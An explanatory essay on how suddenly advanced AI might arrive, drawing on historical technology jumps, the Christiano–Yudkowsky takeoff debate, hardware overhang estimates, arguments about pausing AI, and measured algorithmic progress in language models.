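A network can learn a narrow skill suddenly even though its loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over many skills that it learns at different times. This suggests that a broad ability, such as doing a researcher's whole job, would arrive abruptly only if the network learned many skills at about the same time or if the other skills all depended on a single missing one. That is an extrapolation from tiny models and simple tasks. In October 2026, a chapter in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

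### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020, looked for jumps across the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The group also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a jump to stand out.

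Grace reports the results for 37 trends. Ten events caused clear jumps of more than a century, and another five caused clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. A further 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead, but those trends were too noisy or too short for the jumps to be remarkable. The ten largest were:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
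| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
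| R-7 intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps came less from new technology than from someone's willingness to pay. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and it ran at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and may have been able to build something like it much earlier. Training compute could also jump if someone decided to spend far more on it.

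The size of a jump also depends on which curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which stand in for the earlier trend, fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. If AI progress is already accelerating, a breakthrough that looks like a jump on a straight trend line may be close to what an accelerating curve would predict.

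About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of more than a century. This is a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that people thought had jumped. Even so, some famous candidates showed no large jump. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the previous two years' results. Computer chess never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018.

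These results are weaker evidence against jumps in AI than they first appear. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows nearly ten-million-fold in ten years. A new idea that cut the compute needed for AGI ten-thousandfold would equal less than six years of that growth, so it would not count as even a moderate jump. AlexNet was also compared with a trend of only two years, which is a poor guide to what the next five would have brought.

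Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards, instead of moving the old trend line up and keeping its slope.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer base rate by starting from a Wikipedia list of technologies that had not been selected for having jumped. Of 50 technologies, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. Among technologies that do jump, the chance of a jump in any one year came to about 1%.

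For AI, Sempere raised these figures to about 30% and 2% a year, but admitted he had no principled way to do so. Together they imply a 5% to 6% chance of a very large jump in a given decade. Smaller jumps, of a few years' progress, are presumably more likely and would be enough to upset most forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Which jumps could people have foreseen?

The intercontinental missile was the easiest jump to foresee. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. By Grace's rough calculation, a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. In 1945 the fastest aircraft to make the crossing flew at 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the record by a huge margin. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted the jump and its rough size.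 The time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A forecaster who looked only at the record, which aircraft still held, would have missed the jump.

The trend in explosives gave no such warning of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists could foresee something of the kind once they had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, because splitting a nucleus releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. But they understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, and the first bomb exploded within seven years of the discovery. (Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper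 than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so on a chart of cost there may be no jump at all.)

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought the accepted theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material. A year later a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked at over 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The only warning was the 1986 discovery, which surprised theorists but barely stood out on a chart of temperatures.

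AI forecasters have many trends to work from, as a careful observer of rockets would have had in the early 1950s. But they do not know which measure corresponds to AGI, or at what level, so they cannot project when AGI will arrive as that observer could have done for missiles. They also have no accepted theory of how much learning algorithms could improve. Knowledge of that kind gave physicists a few years' notice of the atomic bomb.

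### Would a crude version come first?

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has made the best-known case that there will be plenty of warning. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world almost as much. He concludes that AI will already have changed the world radically by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

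Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than world output has ever grown.

One objection to expecting steady progress is that humans and chimpanzees have much the same biology and diverged quickly in evolutionary terms, but only humans developed advanced technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more steadily. AI Impacts finds this persuasive and adds that people may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than individual intelligence.

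The history of technology gives this some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in 16 features of products, such as the size of ships, but only 0.7 per trend in the other 22. Jumps were more common in features that were merely desirable than in measures of what people mainly wanted. If developers are aiming directly at general usefulness, it should jump less often than some incidental property would.

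Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of a sudden and disastrous arrival of superintelligent AI, replied in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. Yudkowsky accepted that a technology nearly always has an earlier, worse version, but denied that this version has to matter, because having 95% of the technology does not guarantee even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aircraft, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

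Simple arithmetic underlies Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, less than a twenty-thousandth of the original number is left after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001 instead, the number grows about 22,000-fold. A small change in this ratio can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes good enough at improving AI. AI that is mediocre at this may well come before AI that is excellent at it, but perhaps by only a month.

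Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees is that evolution got from an ape's brain to a human one with fairly few genetic changes, whatever it was selecting for. So a small change in design can sometimes produce a very large gain in general ability. In reply, Christiano gives a reason to think developers would find any useful intermediate stages first, but he does not show that such stages exist.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about the economy. Yudkowsky doubts that intermediate AI could double world output in four years, because laws and bureaucracies hold back so much of it. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes months. Growth could then stay ordinary until AI was able to get around those barriers, and the early warning Christiano expects would never appear in the figures for world output.

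AI systems that fall short of AGI now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so valuable crude versions did come first, as Christiano expected. This doesn't settle the matter, since Yudkowsky had allowed that companies might make money along the way. The 2021 discussions show how hard it is to find a decisive test. In a follow-up conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, might have refuted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had conceded that another result was slight evidence for Christiano's view.

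Christiano's argument is strongest when developers already know which approach to pursue, because they can build a small version, sell it and use the money to build a larger one. The argument is weaker for an idea nobody has had yet. The first version may well be crude, but if the idea comes late, its discoverers can run that version on an enormous amount of hardware from the start.

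## Can idle hardware wait for a better algorithm?

An algorithm discovered later has more hardware to run on. Moravec and others had argued that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Critics usually replied that having good hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg asked what the extra hardware would imply for the speed of AI progress if the critics were right.

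Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, leaving little for more copies. Progress will then depend on how fast new hardware arrives. If software is the last obstacle, computing power will pass the necessary level and keep growing while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, that pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one, and that a late, smooth transition seemed hard to defend.

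If the software arrives D years after hardware first became sufficient to run one AGI, and the available hardware grows by a factor of g each year, this hardware overhang gives the first AGI g^D times as much hardware as it needs. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, a five-year delay would leave room for 243 copies and a ten-year delay for about 59,000. This calculation assumes that software will be the last obstacle, which may not be true.

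Sandberg noted that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He thought research might consist largely of steps that have to follow one another, so that 10,000 people working for one year could not match 1,000 people working for ten.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call it "computing overhang" and describe AIs spreading across existing hardware until they outnumber people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, includes it in a general formula, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as

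rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers it, because developers can scale the system up by buying machines instead of having new ideas. But as a reader of the guide pointed out, this hardware overhang is a one-off gain, and after that the project depends on new hardware like any other.

Modern neural networks blur Sandberg's distinction, because anyone with enough compute to train one can also run many copies of it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) estimated that GPT-4 took thousands of chips to train but could probably run on about eight. The gap between training and running compute grows with model size. Under Chinchilla's recipe, tripling a model's size also triples its training text, so training takes nine times as much compute but running the model takes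 only three times as much. Even an early AGI might therefore arrive less gradually than Sandberg expected in 2010, and a more efficient algorithm found later would allow even more copies.

### Modern programs on old computers

Nobody can measure the overhang for AGI before the algorithm exists. For older problems, though, researchers can run a modern program on an old computer and see how much better the computer could have done. The LessWrong contributor hippke tried this with chess in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess, and hippke wanted to find out how small a computer would have been enough with better software.

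In 10,000 simulated games, hippke played Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, against slower versions of itself and against older programs used to calibrate the ratings. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine, then used old benchmarks to convert these limits into MIPS. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 75% in a match.

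Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, 2,850 Elo, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 desktop processor from 1994 performs 70 MIPS. An ordinary home computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program.

Deep Blue was a supercomputer, so it is fairer to compare Stockfish 8 with the best ordinary chess programs of each period. The gap was slightly more than ten years at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. It was narrower on the slower machines of the 386 era, which were too slow for any algorithm to achieve much. Hippke suspected that future programs would not widen the gap beyond three orders of magnitude. The dates could be off by up to two years, and the simulated machines had more memory than some real ones.

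Neural networks did worse on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo, and some old computers may be unable to run the larger networks at all. An estimate of the overhang therefore shouldn't count every existing chip. If AGI needs a new kind of chip, or far more memory than older chips have, much of the existing hardware will be useless for it, and developers will have to wait for manufacturers to build suitable chips.

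Christiano asked for the reverse test, an old program on a new computer, and hippke reported the results in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had been among the strongest of their day, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish. This proved that it was weaker but not by how much. So hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Processors costing under $1,000 had become only about eight times as fast at running Stockfish in those eight years. The extra speed closed between 30% and 50% of the gap in strength, depending on how one measures the gap, so better algorithms explain the other 50% to 70%. (Hippke tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.)

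Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both tests on a different problem. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They gave three old solvers and three new ones the same 200 formulas, with a limit of 15 minutes for each, on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. The average numbers solved were:

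| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. The rest of the table is more relevant to overhang. Twenty years of better hardware let the old solvers solve 27 more formulas on average, and the new solvers 97 more. Grasp, the oldest solver, went from 73 to just 76. Much of the new computer's power was of little use for these problems until somebody wrote software that could exploit it. However, the number of formulas solved is a crude measure, and Fichte and colleagues warn that other solvers or formulas might give a different result.

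In these fields, existing hardware could have done far more with better algorithms. But the algorithms improved over years. Stockfish got better with each version, and each version used up a little of the overhang. For AGI to arrive suddenly, most of the gain would have to come at once.

### How many copies could run?

Suppose developers find an algorithm for AGI, finish training and turn the largest existing site, Colossus 2, over to running it. At 30% of their maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, its 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform

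1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The site could therefore produce

4.5 × 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 2.25 × 10⁸ tokens per second

or 225 million. At ten tokens a second, which is perhaps three times as fast as people talk, that is enough for some 22 million copies. The number depends directly on the cost per token, which nobody knows for AGI. An algorithm that needed a hundredth of the compute would allow over two billion copies, and one that needed a hundred times as much would allow about 225,000.

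The figure of 22 million copies is an upper bound because memory also limits how many can run. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic unless the chip processes many conversations at once with the same weights. Each conversation also needs its own memory to store the model's intermediate results for the text so far. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1.5 million of them have 120 million gigabytes. Divided among 22 million copies, that is a little over 5 gigabytes each, before subtracting the space needed for the weights.

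Long tasks can need much more memory. If the model stores half a megabyte for every token it has read or written, a copy that is 100,000 tokens into a task takes up 50 gigabytes. The site could then hold at most 2.4 million copies, about a ninth of the first estimate. Engineers can shrink this data or move it to cheaper memory, but that usually makes the model slower or less accurate.

Even a few million copies would be a very large workforce. It is less clear how much they could achieve in research, because Sandberg's point about research teams applies to them too. If discoveries depend on long sequences of steps, adding copies has limited value, and the speed of each copy matters more. Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected digital minds to run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones. A developer cannot get that speed just by adding chips, since a language model must finish each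 token before starting the next.

### Is any of it really idle?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that researchers with a promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get. A large overhang would exist at the crucial moment only if they had developed the system for years on modest machines and waited until it was almost finished to scale it up. The essay also argues that more hardware would probably not help so quickly, because many algorithms are hard to split across many processors.

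The market for chips supports the objection. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Companies wouldn't pay such prices if good chips were sitting idle.

But chips that are already in use could be switched to running an AGI. More than half of the world's working AI compute was probably outside the five leading laboratories at the end of 2025, and running an AGI could be worth more than many of the current uses of that compute. At $3 an hour for an H100, each of the 22 million copies in the example would cost about 20 cents an hour, and each of the 2.4 million about $1.90. If a copy could do skilled work, its developer could outbid most other users. The Colossus deal shows that a contract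 can transfer the use of hundreds of thousands of chips without anyone building a new data centre.

Taking over all other working AI chips at the end of 2025 would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by only seven to ten, while better algorithms in chess gained a factor of 100 to 1,000. A large overhang would therefore have to come mostly from an algorithm that reduces the compute AGI needs.

That also weakens the objection. Researchers can use every chip they own and still have an overhang if they are unknowingly using them inefficiently. In 1994, a 486 could have beaten Kasparov with a better chess program, but nobody had written one. The objection is stronger against the claim that an overhang could take effect within days. Researchers would presumably test a new algorithm on small models first, then on larger ones, and a full training run takes months. They would notice the improvement during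 that time, although people outside the laboratory might not.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Hardware overhang has become a standard argument against pausing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train much larger models than before, and capabilities quickly catch up with their previous trend. Society and safety researchers have less time to deal with each new level of ability than they would have without a ban. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* lists a higher chance of such a fast takeoff among its main objections to a pause.

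This overhang differs from Shulman and Sandberg's because a law, rather than a missing idea, holds back training. Its size depends on what keeps growing during the ban. At the recent rate of improvement, five years of better chips would let the same budget buy about seven times as much training compute. If training compute itself kept growing at its old rate, it would increase 3,125-fold in five years, mostly because of higher spending. After a five-year ban, developers could make that full jump only if they could immediately spend as much as they would have been spending without the ban.

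AI Impacts searched for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record, which didn't change from 1939 to 1947 and made little further progress until 1963. The Second World War interrupted the record attempts while engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the earlier trend. Building record cars was also a small pursuit, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if it had been more important.

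Optical fibre showed the expected pattern more clearly, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause occurred because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, where most earlier generations had needed one. Since no ban caused it, fibre is a poor precedent for a pause by law, but it modestly supports the original argument, in which progress waits for a missing piece and then catches up.

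AI Impacts suggests several reasons why bans might not lead to catch-up growth. Governments seldom remove restrictions completely. For example, biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed, strict guidelines replaced the ban. Investors and skilled people also move to other fields. And since AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, a ban would slow the improvement of chips too. The search is only weak evidence, however, because few of the technologies had stopped for an outside reason and then restarted. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result.

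AI progress also depends partly on practice. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer who had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. A pause would reduce the revenue, talent and data that AI products bring in. If regulators instead raised a ceiling on training compute gradually, developers would have no large backlog of compute to use at once. A policy that made compute more expensive would not create this kind of overhang.

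*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, argues that a pause would leave safety researchers less time in the last and most dangerous stage of AI development only if developers then used up the overhang very quickly. If that stage would have taken two years without a pause, they would have to do so in months or perhaps a year. This is unlikely, according to the essay, because chips, algorithms, infrastructure and staff would all have fallen behind. If AGI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause would give researchers more time overall.

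These answers are strong when applied to a ban that halts the whole industry, but weaker when applied to a limit on only the largest training runs, which is probably easier to agree on. Under such a limit, companies would still buy chips to serve their users, and researchers would still improve algorithms on smaller models. After a few years, developers would have the chips and better methods, and could start a much larger run as soon as the law allowed.

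Some people have used overhang as a reason to develop AGI sooner. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that shorter timelines seemed likely to mean a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same reasoning. If the smartest AIs always needed a sizeable share of the world's hardware to run, no single breakthrough could release thousands of them at once. The page rejects racing ahead as suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems with human interests. The reasoning also fails at present because AIs don't need that much hardware. Laboratories have been racing for years, and one computing site could still run millions of copies of a trillion-weight model.

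## Do breakthroughs in machine learning depend on computing power?

In modern machine learning, the ideas have often come before the hardware needed to make them work, whereas in chess the hardware was ready before the program. The advances that made the largest difference were AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. Each combined parts that researchers had known for years, and worked partly because computers had become fast enough.

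### AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it can recognise a wheel in any position. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network of this kind in 1980, and Yann LeCun had trained one to read handwritten digits by 1989. AlexNet also used recent techniques, such as switching off random units during training to keep the network from just memorising its examples.

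The biggest change was in size. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games, which do many simple sums at once. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the chips' memory and by how long they were willing to train it, and that faster chips and more data alone would probably improve it. The data mattered as much as the chips, and ImageNet had existed only since 2009.

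AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, the drop to 15.3% would have taken more than four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend, though that trend covers only two years of results. Progress remained faster than it had been before AlexNet, and the winning error rate was below 4% by 2015.

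### The transformer

Until 2017 most language networks were recurrent. The LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, processes a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A GPU cannot start on one token until it has finished the previous one, so much of its capacity goes unused. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets a network draw on any part of a text and weight it by relevance. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. The resulting network, the transformer, can process every token of a training passage at the same time.

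The transformer's first translation results, in 2017, were good but did not look like a break in the history of AI. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. On a standard test of English–German translation, it beat the best earlier systems, which had scored about 26, by about two points and used less than a third of their training compute. The transformer's advantage became much clearer as developers trained larger models.

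### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. During this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful reasoning more likely. This method, reinforcement learning, is decades old, and people had been asking models to write out their reasoning since 2022.

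Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and each has a 1% chance of success, it has a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from. With a 0.01% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is below 1%. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because ordinary language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones under reinforcement learning, but finds no conclusive measurement of how the gain from it changes with scale.

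Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training o1, assuming nearly all of it went into the underlying model. That is almost two million times the compute used to train the larger 2017 transformer. The reasoning training may have used fairly little compute, but it depended on years of spending on larger models.

Copying the idea behind OpenAI's o1 took much less computing power than developing it. Four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, using about a tenth of o1's estimated training compute. Smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning also gained much of its skill. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and a model with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%, but a version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%.

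### How much did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI estimated two rates of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting straight lines to the scores of record-setting models. The ten models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, improved by 6 points a year. The thirteen with it, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026), improved by 14 points a year.

The initial jump was small. O1-mini scored 136.6, about 4 points above the older line, or less than eight months of progress at the earlier rate. The faster growth that followed mattered more. If the older line had continued, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost three years ahead of that line. A forecaster who raised the old line by 4 points in September 2024 to account for the jump would still have been about 15 points too low.

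METR's time horizon also grew faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The rates depend on which tasks METR uses. Its older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, so the speed-up appears in both sets. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) re-analysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although an individual model's time horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

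### Did one idea cause the speed-up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. For the ECI, the time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not prove that progress changed speed abruptly.

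Reasoning training probably explains much of the speed-up on both the ECI and the time horizon, but developers changed other things within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning of every kind and let models do far more computation for each answer. The timing is uncertain too. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dates the ECI's speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. With so few record-setting models, a fitted date could easily be off by that much.

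The speed-up may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The measures that did show one mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

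The faster pace may also have been temporary. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase the compute they spent on it much faster than their total budgets. They can no longer do so once it takes a large share. But Epoch AI still put the rate at 14 points a year in November 2026, more than two years after o1-preview.

### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

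*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a total gain of 22,000-fold from that study and investigates which inventions could account for it.

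The first experiments were ablations, which replace one modern component with an older one and measure how much extra compute the network then needs. In a transformer with 3.6 million weights, a newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the rule that sets a unit's output, cut it by a factor of 1.17. Newer schedules for adjusting the size of each training step reduced it by less than 5%.

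These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four components predicted a 3.43-fold gain, but replacing all four at once showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. Their experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, including the change from the LSTM to the transformer. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

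They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. With the constants rounded, the curves are

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

where L is the loss and C is training compute. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the gain, one sets the two losses equal and works out how much more compute the LSTM needs. It needs about 6 times as much to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles this ratio, which reaches about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for the largest runs of 2023.

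The paper's more exact figure is 1,309, and it has two parts. Early developers followed Kaplan's advice and made their transformers too large for the amount of text, so part of the gain had to wait for Chinchilla's better balance:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
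| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together these changes account for a 3,360-fold gain, 88% of it from the two that depend on scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, other inventions or errors in the curves. (Earlier versions of the paper differ. One accounted for 6,930-fold, and that figure is still in the abstract.)

The extrapolation is very long because the final experiments took only three days on eight GPUs. The largest transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, four orders of magnitude below the compute in the table. The LSTM runs stayed under 10¹⁷ FLOP, and an LSTM would need about 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer. If the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP is kept fixed, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Researchers have also spent years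 learning how to train large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, which might do better with similar attention.

Gundlach and colleagues may have missed some recent progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek's and other Chinese models that the ablations left out. But some of those could also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain for networks that use only some of their weights at a time, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain grew with compute. The size of the gains is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly likely that some of the most important ones grew with scale.

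### Ideas that need compute to show their value

If an idea's gain grows with scale, its value depends on when people try it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed by perhaps a factor of 20 over a decade. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, gives a factor of 32 over the same period. Developers at the frontier gained a factor of thousands from the same inventions because they kept building larger models.

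Chinchilla's recipe is an example of a breakthrough whose benefit grows with computing power. By the paper's formula, switching to it from Kaplan's recipe saves a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. A researcher with a small budget could have tried the better recipe and reasonably decided that it wasn't worth using.

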